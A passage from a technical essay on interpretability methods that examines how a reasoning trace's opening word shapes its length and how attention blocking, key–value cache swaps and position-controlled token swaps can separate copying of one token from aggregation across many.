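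For comparison, they blocked every third position's access to the first word, regardless of J. This affected 33% of positions, while the thresholds affected between 0.6% and 23%, yet it closed less of the gap for every model on both sets of questions. So the effect depends on which positions are blocked.

The other two sets are less tidy. The table gives the share of the gap closed, calculated from the average lengths.

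| Questions | Model | Every third position | J above 0.2 | J above 0.1 | J above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Qwen-1.5B | 15% | 42% | 51% | 67% |
| FOLIO | Qwen-7B | 27% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| FOLIO | Llama-8B | 15% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| HumanEval | Qwen-1.5B | 26% | 42% | 55% | 26% |
| HumanEval | Qwen-7B | 39% | 15% | 30% | 37% |
| HumanEval | Llama-8B | 37% | 6% | 4% | 34% |

On the programming tasks, periodic blocking (every third position) did better than blocking the positions selected by thresholds in two of the three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first word has less effect on these tasks to begin with and that the thresholds select too few positions. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because on FOLIO the thresholds selected at most 3.4% of positions for the two Qwen models and still did much better than periodic blocking.

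A closed gap also doesn't show that both kinds of trace moved towards each other. With Qwen-7B on FOLIO and a threshold of 0.1, traces starting with "First" grew from 283 to 663 tokens, while those starting with "Okay" only went from 926 to 891. Perhaps long reasoning is the default and "First" suppresses it. But a block that merely confused the model, and made short traces ramble, would produce the same numbers. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of reasoning traces, concedes that suppressing attention forces a model to process information unlike anything in its training. (The first word comes after the question, so blocking it at least leaves any sink at the start of the sequence in place.)

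The Llama results on FOLIO are harder to explain by confusion, because traces starting with "First" grew from 250 to 492 tokens while those starting with "Okay" shrank from 993 to 648. Blocking attention to some other early word at the same positions would measure the disturbance directly.

More seriously, the blocking experiment no longer holds the text fixed. In one example about the ages of a brother and sister, the two traces were 125 and 1,030 tokens long without blocking, and 178 and 168 with it. Both blocked traces continued with the same sentence right after the first word. Blocking had changed the early text, so some of the 51 to 96% may come from the steering that the exchange experiment was designed to exclude. Blocking only after a fixed 200-token opening would avoid this.

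In a second intervention, Liu and colleagues left attention unchanged and, at the sensitive positions, drew the next token from the model's predictions for the other first word. Traces starting with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and those starting with "Okay" became 53 to 90% shorter. Evidently, a few word choices can redirect a whole trace. But the substituted predictions come from a complete run with the other word, so they reflect its influence through every path.

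### Fixed tokens, changed states

The exchange experiment keeps the later tokens fixed, but not the model's internal states at those tokens, because the model has to process the edited text again. For example, the comma after "Okay" in the goldfish trace has the same initial encoding after the exchange, but from the first attention layer on, its state can include information from whichever word comes first. The same is true of the other 198 tokens.

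The same problem arises in the key–value cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *KVEraser* (2026) points out that editing the text leaves only the entries before the edited span valid. *PatchKV* (2026) likewise notes that the entries for unchanged tokens that follow it can still depend on the old text.

So the exchange rules out the early text as the only route, but it leaves two others possible. Later positions may attend directly to the first word, or they may attend to a relay, such as the comma, that stored the word's influence earlier. The commas in the party stories stored sentiment in this way.

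The share of the gap that closes under blocking doesn't measure how much of the first word's effect travels directly. A blocked position can still get information about the first word from the unblocked positions around it, which have all had access to that word. A blocked position may also have relayed this information to later positions, in which case blocking it cuts the indirect route as well. If the comma is among the sensitive positions, for example, the block stops it from storing anything about "Okay", which affects every later position that relies on the comma.

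Cutting only one route at a time can also mislead, because if either route can replace the other, each will look dispensable when tested alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem in GPT-2, where some backup attention heads show a significant effect only after researchers disable the heads that normally do the same job.

### Swapping the stored keys and values

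A cleaner experiment would mix the caches of two runs. One run processes a 200-token opening that starts with "Okay", and the other processes the same opening with "First" in its place. The researcher then combines the first word's keys and values from one run with those of the next 198 tokens from the other. The model recomputes the last token, because its state produces the next prediction, and continues from there.

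| First word's keys and values | Next 198 tokens' keys and values | Rest of the trace if the route is direct | Rest of the trace if the route is a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" run | "Okay" run | long | long |
| "First" run | "Okay" run | short | long |
| "Okay" run | "First" run | long | short |
| "First" run | "First" run | short | short |

The middle rows separate the routes with a method close to path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used to isolate a direct connection between two attention heads by freezing the components in between. Liu and colleagues did not run such an experiment and leave the analysis of internal states to future work.

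Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, ran a version of this experiment on a different kind of information. The text gives a rule, for example that a customer can cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and then the status changes to "shipped". Li replaced the keys and values of the status and kept those of all later tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, answering without a chain of thought, the decision did not change. Recomputing the later tokens as well fully corrected the decision. The model had evidently stored the consequence of the status at later tokens and used that stored information to decide.

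When Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought first, replacing the status alone was enough. This may not mean that the first word also has a direct route, even though the models write a chain of thought after the replacement. There is an obvious reason for a chain of thought to refer back to an order's status, but not to "Okay".

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped caches between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, extending the swap one token at a time. Most of the effect came from a few positions, and for some behaviours the result depended heavily on whether the swap included the last token of the prompt. The same stepwise method could show whether the comma after "Okay" has an unusually large effect. They also checked whether the outputs fell into repetitive loops, which is essential when the outcome being measured is length. In one of their tasks, a swap caused such loops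 in 17 to 41% of the outputs.

The separate effects of the two routes need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the complete exchange shortens the rest of a trace from 1,019 tokens to 347, as "First" did in Qwen-7B on GSM8K, while swapping only the first word's cache entries gives 700 and swapping only the later ones gives 800. The separate effects are then 319 and 219 tokens, which leaves 134 of the 672-token reduction unexplained. Starting from the "First" run instead, restoring the first word's entries would add 453 tokens, not 319. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the leftover an interaction effect and show that patching includes it in only one direction. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), some partial cache swaps restored an answer in one direction but failed to transfer it in the other.

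Vaidvanathan and colleagues also find that interactions tend to be small when the two inputs are nearly identical, as they are here. But trace length depends on hundreds of sampled tokens, and a small early difference can grow a lot by the end. It would be safer to measure the next-token predictions at the sensitive positions, in both directions, before measuring the length.

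## Position-controlled follow-up tests and what they cannot show

Suppose a probe on the model's hidden state at the last token of a film review accurately predicts whether new reviews are favourable. The model may have copied an early word or combined many words. A researcher can start to find out which by changing the reviews and checking whether the probe's output changes accordingly, without intervening on the model's internals. A position-controlled test changes only the token that holds the evidence or the position of that evidence.

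### Crossing the first token with the rest

Let A stand for favourable evidence and B for unfavourable evidence. The researcher writes four versions of each review, one for each combination of first token (A or B) and remaining evidence (all A or all B). The table shows the share of reviews that the probe classifies as A, using invented numbers.

| | Rest is A | Rest is B | Effect of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
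| First token is A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| First token is B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Effect of the first token | 0.68 | 0.68 | |

If the model only copied the first token, the rates would be 1 in the top row and 0 in the row below. If it ignored the first token, the rates would be 1 in the left column and 0 in the right. Here the first token shifts the rate by 0.68 and the rest of the sequence shifts it by 0.28, so the feature mostly copies the first token, with some contribution from later tokens. If the rest consists of eight equally influential tokens, each shifts the rate by 0.035, about a nineteenth of the first token's effect.

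As with the rows of bits, overall accuracy would hide most of this. If the rest of the review determines the label and the first token agrees with that label in 80% of reviews, the probe scores 84% overall. This is above the copy baseline of 80%, but the probe is right on only 30% of the reviews where the first token disagrees with the label.

Reporting all four rates is best because the relative size of the two effects depends on the scale. In log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the first token's effect is 4.74 and the other tokens' effect is 3.04, so the first token's share of the total falls from 71% to 61%.

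Averages can also hide an effect completely. Suppose the feature is the parity of a row of bits, and "the rest" is the parity of all the bits except the first. The four rates are then 0, 1, 1 and 0. Changing the first bit always flips the parity, but changing it from 0 to 1 raises the rate by 1 in one column and lowers it by 1 in the other, so its average effect is zero.

The first-word experiment on reasoning traces has the same two-by-two design, with the remaining length of the trace as the outcome.

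### Moving the decisive token

The two-by-two table doesn't show whether the first token matters because of its position or its content. To find out, the researcher swaps the decisive token with a neutral one elsewhere in the text. The swap keeps the length constant, which matters because the attention weight on any one token tends to fall as a text gets longer. A start marker stays in place to keep the attention sink intact, so "first" means position 2.

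In the table, N is a neutral token, and each row gives the feature that the probe should find.

| Sequence | Copying from position 1 | Copying the first emotive word | Adding up all emotive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A N N N N N | A | A | A |
| N N N A N N | no signal | A | A |
| N A N B N B | no signal | A | B |
| N B N B N A | no signal | B | B |

The first two rows identify copying from a fixed position, but separating copying by content from aggregation requires conflicting evidence. The last two rows contain the same words in a different order, so a model that adds them up gives the same answer both times, while a model that copies the first or last emotive word changes its answer.

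In practice, copying by content can also depend on position. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured this with prompts made of random tokens. One token, the anchor, recurs several times and ends the prompt, so an induction circuit should predict one of the tokens that followed the anchor earlier. They averaged over thousands of random prompts, typically 5,000, so that no particular token could favour any position.

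All seven models tested gave higher probability to the tokens that had followed the anchor, but to different degrees at different positions. Mistral-7B favoured the later ones. Gemma-2-9B favoured those in the middle of the prompt when the anchor recurred only a few times, and those at the end when it recurred often. In 13 of 16 comparisons, disabling the heads that behave most like induction heads lowered these probabilities more than disabling random heads did, which suggests that the models were copying by content. A curve that rises or falls with position is therefore weak evidence of copying from a fixed place. The first column of the table contains a stronger prediction, that the signal disappears as soon as the token leaves position 1.

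Moving a token changes the place of the evidence, but it also changes the token's positional encoding, its distance to the position where the probe reads, and how many earlier tokens its state can absorb information from. If the feature weakens after a move from position 1 to position 5, any of these other changes could be the reason.

The surrounding text may also change a word's meaning. "Dreadful" at the start of a review is a verdict on the film. In "The butler has a dreadful secret", the same word describes the plot, and a good sentiment model should respond to it less. Many tokenisers also treat a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space as different tokens. The random tokens used by Bajaj and colleagues avoid changes of meaning, but a model may process random strings differently from ordinary text. Running the test on both random and ordinary text helps, because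 their weaknesses differ.

### Swapping one position at a time

To build a single-swap profile, the researcher replaces the token at position 1 with one that carries the opposite evidence, records the change in the probe's score, restores the token, and repeats this at each later position. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess in advance which token is decisive. Copying from a fixed position produces one peak that stays in place from text to text. Copying by content produces one peak that moves with the relevant word, and adding up evidence across tokens produces a low, broad profile.

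The changes can serve as the contributions in the formula for the effective number of sources. In the invented example, the first token has an effect of 0.68 and each of the eight others has an effect of 0.035. The effects sum to 0.96 and their squares sum to 0.472, so the effective number is 0.96²/0.472, or about 1.95. Two equal sources would give 2, which is almost the same, so researchers should publish the profile as well.

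Deleting tokens is riskier than swapping them. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the output regardless of the evidence, so methods based on removal may attribute most of the output to the question. A swap that preserves grammar causes less of this disruption.

Single swaps don't fully show how the majority or parity of a row of bits depends on each position. In a row of nine ones, flipping any single bit leaves the majority unchanged, so the profile is zero everywhere, although the answer depends on the whole row. In a row with five ones and four zeros, flipping a single bit changes the majority only if that bit is a one, so the profile shows five sources. With parity, flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every position has the full effect. The profile correctly shows that all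 nine bits matter, but the effects can't be shares of the answer, because flipping two bits together leaves the parity unchanged.

Flipping groups of tokens resolves these cases. For a starting row of nine ones, the table shows the percentage of groups of each size that change the answer when flipped.

| Bits reversed together | Copying from position 1 | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 100% |
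| 4 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For copying, swapping a group of positions has an effect only if the group includes position 1, which a random group of four does four times out of nine. For majority, the effect depends only on how many positions are swapped. A researcher who tried only single swaps and the complete swap would therefore find that majority responds to the complete swap but not to any single one.

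### Controls for position, site and readout

Some probes perform well because they detect a state's position in the text, just as the distance to the newline alone predicts a line's character count fairly well.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) patched individual states from a model's chain of thought into runs in which the model had to answer at once. They then trained probes to predict from a state whether its patch would produce the right answer. They had to account for position because patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating a state's position.

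The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but no longer matched the labels to the right questions. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes had an AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains only a small part of the result. On questions about causes, however, the real probe for Qwen failed, with an AUC of 0.52, just 0.04 above its control.

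They also gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. Those probes scored 0.62 and 0.60, so the states contain some information about their position.

The shuffled labels rule out a probe that uses only the position, but they don't rule out copying. If every state held a copy of the review's first word, a probe could predict the sentiment from that copy. Shuffling the labels within positions would break the link between the word and the label, and the score would fall to chance as it would for an aggregating model. A researcher also needs the copy baseline, calculated separately for each position.

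The second control repeats the same intervention at other positions in the sentence. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models prefer "John". They replaced the states at one position, in three layers of the 160-million-parameter model, with random vectors of the same length. The table gives the resulting change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name.

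| Position of the random state | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| First "John" | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Second "John" | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| "Mary" | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The token after the first "John" | −0.82 | −4.45 |

At the end of training, intervening at the token after the first "John", a control position, did slightly more damage than the same intervention at the second "John". The change of −4.13 at the second "John" therefore does not show that this position has a special role at that stage. However, it is the only tested position where the effect changes sign during training.

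They also replaced the states at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had "Alice" there, and got nearly the same changes as with random vectors. The effect therefore comes from losing the original state and isn't evidence of copying a name. To test for copying, they selected a set of heads on separate prompts, then changed only the value vectors that these heads take from the *first* "John". The heads' contribution shifted from "John" to the new name in all four early models they tested. This shift shows that the heads carry the name, whereas disrupting a position shows only that the position matters.

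The third control varies where the researcher measures the result. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured the probability of the same noun appearing next, either directly after the repetitions or in a new sentence. In all three models tested directly after the repetitions, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. In the new sentence, it generally rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.22 after three copies and 0.07 after 30.

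Wang reports a drop in all 13 models tested on the new sentence, but the drop can never be negative because it is measured from each word's highest probability to its probability after thirty copies. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 start to fall before thirty copies. So a researcher who kept adding favourable words to a review, and read the result only one sentence later, might see the signal weaken and wrongly conclude that the model ignores the added words. The sentiment probe could sensibly be read directly after the evidence, after the next comma or period, and at the end of the text.

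### Intermediate results

The rate of 0.70 in the invented table could mean that the first token slightly outweighs the rest in every review, and that small differences between reviews decide the outcome. It could also mean that the model copies the first token in 70% of the reviews and ignores it in the other 30%. The probe's scores before thresholding should form one cluster near the threshold in the first case and two separate clusters in the second.

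Even within one text, a language model may use several strategies at once. In their lists of twenty groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found many answers that did not match the prediction from the place, the name or the pointer to the answer. These answers clustered around the place that the patched state indicated, so a patch indicating the tenth group might produce an item from the ninth or eleventh. If the test had offered only two possible answers, this pattern would have looked like noise. A separate model that combined the place, name and pointer mechanisms predicted the language model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

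An effect halfway between those predicted for copying and aggregation is ambiguous. To show that a model mixes the two strategies, researchers need separate results for conditions that might favour one of them, such as early and late positions, short and long texts, or strong and weak opening words.

### Evidence that occurs more than once

The row of nine ones is an extreme case of redundancy, but ordinary documents have the same problem. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables in *One Fact, Many Places*. In such documents, a number from a chart often reappears in the text or in a summary. They masked the place that a benchmark lists as the source of the answer, and then every place that states the same fact.

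When the fact had such copies, between 41% and 56% of each model's correct answers stayed correct after the first masking but not after the second. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed place was hidden, and 31% did when all the copies were hidden. When the fact appeared nowhere else, only 16% stayed correct after the first masking. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions with copies per model, but the difference is large in all four models.

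Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse. Masking one region tests whether that region is necessary. Masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used, because the answer stays the same when either copy alone is masked and may fail when both are, whichever one the model normally uses.

Swaps can also make the copies disagree. If the chart has 92 and the sentence below it has 87, the model's answer shows which one it used. But the contradiction itself could change which copy the model uses. The model might usually use the chart and turn to the text only when it detects a conflict.

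Removing random groups doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deletion can identify what a model's claim was based on. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. A method that fits its estimates to 64 random deletions per claim reached only 0.51, no better than chance, on the one model for which it was reported. The researchers believe that deletion measures something other than what the claim was based on, since the model can still produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from memory. Swapping in a false value avoids the memory problem, because the model is unlikely to have memorised that value.

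### The language of a passage

Few features are as redundant as the language of a text, since almost any word gives it away. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how this feature reaches the position where a model has to use it. Each prompt starts with a small table that assigns letters to four languages, for example W to Finnish, K to Japanese, V to Swedish and Z to Turkish. A passage of three sentences follows, and then one of five instructions. These are the five arms of the experiment for a Japanese passage:

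| Arm | Instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | The next sentence |
| Report | Name the language | Japanese |
| Flexible | Give the letter for the language | K |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its letter | V |

All five arms use the same table and passage, so any difference between the arms comes from the instruction. The flexible arm requires the model to identify the language and then use it, while the supplied arm requires only the second step.

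The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Mazaheri examined the state at the end of the prompt with a "lens", an averaged linear map from each layer to the output that turns a state into a ranking of all possible next tokens. The language's name ranked 0.089 higher in the flexible arm than in the control arm, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model answered 94% of the questions correctly in both arms.

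This comparison needs label symmetry, meaning that both prompts include the table of letters even though only the flexible task uses it. The table contains the word "Japanese", so if it appeared only in the flexible prompt, the lens could pick up the name from the table. When Mazaheri deliberately broke the symmetry, the difference rose from 0.089 to 0.113, an inflation of 26%, because a copied label was counted as a feature the model had inferred from the passage.

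A linear probe trained jointly on four of the arms was less selective than the lens. It identified the language in all four, including the control arm, where its accuracy was 58%, compared with 9% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe could therefore decode the language even when the task did not require it.

### Where the language arrives

In the main patching experiment, Mazaheri took the state at the end of one prompt and put it into a run on a prompt in another language, then used the lens to measure how far the readout had moved towards the new language three to five layers later. The effect peaked at layer 39, where it was at least 17 times as large as at any layer below a window in the middle of the network. Replacing only that layer's attention output had 85% of the effect of replacing the whole state. No feed-forward block tested inside the window contributed positively.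 In the control arm, the peak was about a seventh as pronounced, so the instruction affects how much information attention brings in.

The figure of 17 depends on a measure that distinguishes the top ranks well. On a percentile scale, ranks 1 and 25 among 248,320 tokens are almost the same, and the peak was only 1.1 to 2.7 times as high as the values in earlier layers.

Mazaheri also compared how often the patched model gave the letter predicted by language transfer with how often it gave the other wrong letters. For example, if the original passage is Japanese and the other passage is Turkish, a patch that transfers the language should make the model look up Turkish in the *original* table and answer Z. The other wrong letters are a better baseline than the unpatched run, because a patch that merely ruined the computation would also produce the predicted letter a quarter of the time by chance.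 An earlier version of the analysis without this baseline gave six confident false positives.

Patches up to layer 33 had no effect on the answer. When the last twelve positions of the prompt were patched at layer 39, the model chose the predicted letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the average wrong letter, and accuracy on the original task fell to 55%. From layer 48 on, accuracy was about 20%, and the patch replaced the later computation rather than transferring a language.

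The effect grew with the number of patched positions. In a smaller run, replacing only the last position changed the choice by 2.5 points, which is within the noise, while replacing four changed it by 12.5 points and replacing twelve changed it by 34. A researcher who patched only one position might have concluded that the model doesn't use the language there.

The lens readout and the model's answer could also differ. Replacing only the attention output at layer 39 shifted the readout strongly towards the new language but produced the predicted answer in 1 of 80 pairs. Replacing the whole state at that layer produced the predicted answer in 29.

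### Why the source remains open

These results show when information about the language reaches the end of the prompt, but not which part of the passage it comes from. Mazaheri replaced the states at the last twelve tokens of the passage with those from a passage in another language. This moved the readout by at most 0.0025, compared with 0.035 for a patch at the end of the prompt. Mazaheri attributes the small effect to redundancy, since the whole passage establishes the language and the last words are only a small part of it.

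That is plausible, but the null result fits other explanations. The model might copy the language from the first word, or from a relay outside the last twelve tokens. The timing of the patches may also matter, because Mazaheri gives figures only for combined patches at layers 39 and 42, and attention in layer 39 has already drawn on the passage by the time that layer produces its output. These patches test, as intended, whether later layers can recover the original language, but they come too late to locate the source of the main transfer. Mazaheri therefore calls the earlier form of the feature "unlocalised rather than distributed".

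Swapping groups of words would help show whether the information comes from one token or several. The passages come from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, so a researcher could mix two versions of one passage. Finnish and Swedish, which share an alphabet, would suit this better than Japanese and Swedish. In each row of the table, the rest of the passage is Finnish.

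| Part in Swedish | Copying from the first word | Copying from the last word | Combining all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first word | Swedish | Finnish | Finnish |
| The last word | Finnish | Swedish | Finnish |
| Everything except the first word | Finnish | Swedish | Swedish |
| The first of three equal sentences | Swedish | Finnish | Finnish |
| The first two of three equal sentences | Swedish | Finnish | Swedish |

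The third row is the most informative test for copying from the start of the passage, because a single Finnish word would have to outweigh all the remaining text.

Testing random mixtures of the two languages can reveal a source that nobody suspected. For each passage, the researcher puts every word into Swedish or Finnish by coin toss, then compares the model's answers when a given word is Swedish with its answers when that word is Finnish. If the model copies from one position, that position has an effect of 1 and all the others have an effect near zero. If the model takes the majority of 41 equally important words, each word has an effect of about 0.125, which is the probability that the other 40 are tied. A single swap in the pure Finnish passage would have shown no effect, but random mixing brings the passage close enough to a tie that one word can change the answer. With 1,000 mixtures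 the standard error is about 0.03, small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.125 from zero.

Even a clear result would have limits. The model may treat one Swedish word in a Finnish passage as a name or a quotation. Translations also rarely keep the same number of tokens or the same word order, so the researcher would have to select sentences that match closely. Finally, a mixed passage has no right answer, so even if the model combines all the words in this test, it might rely on fewer of them when they are all in one language.

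The results also depend on which prompts are paired. In a second task, tracking objects through swaps, Mazaheri repeated one set of 42 patches with four random pairings of prompts. The pairings produced 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant effects, and only 14 effects were significant in all four. Most of the effects that were significant in only some pairings were small and came from individual heads, so a group that appears to matter under only one pairing should not count as a source.

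Swapping words identifies the source tokens, but not how information travels from them to the end of the prompt. To trace that path, the researcher would replace the internal states at groups of passage positions. The replacement is made at the output of layer 38, which is the input to the attention in layer 39. Replacing the states of the whole passage serves as the positive control.

The two kinds of swap can give different results. If the word swaps show that dozens of words contribute, but replacing the state at the passage's final period is enough to change the answer, the model has aggregated the words at the period and copied the result to the end of the prompt. If the word swaps show that the first word matters, but the answer changes only when the states at many positions are replaced together, the model has copied one word to many positions and later uses the copies together.
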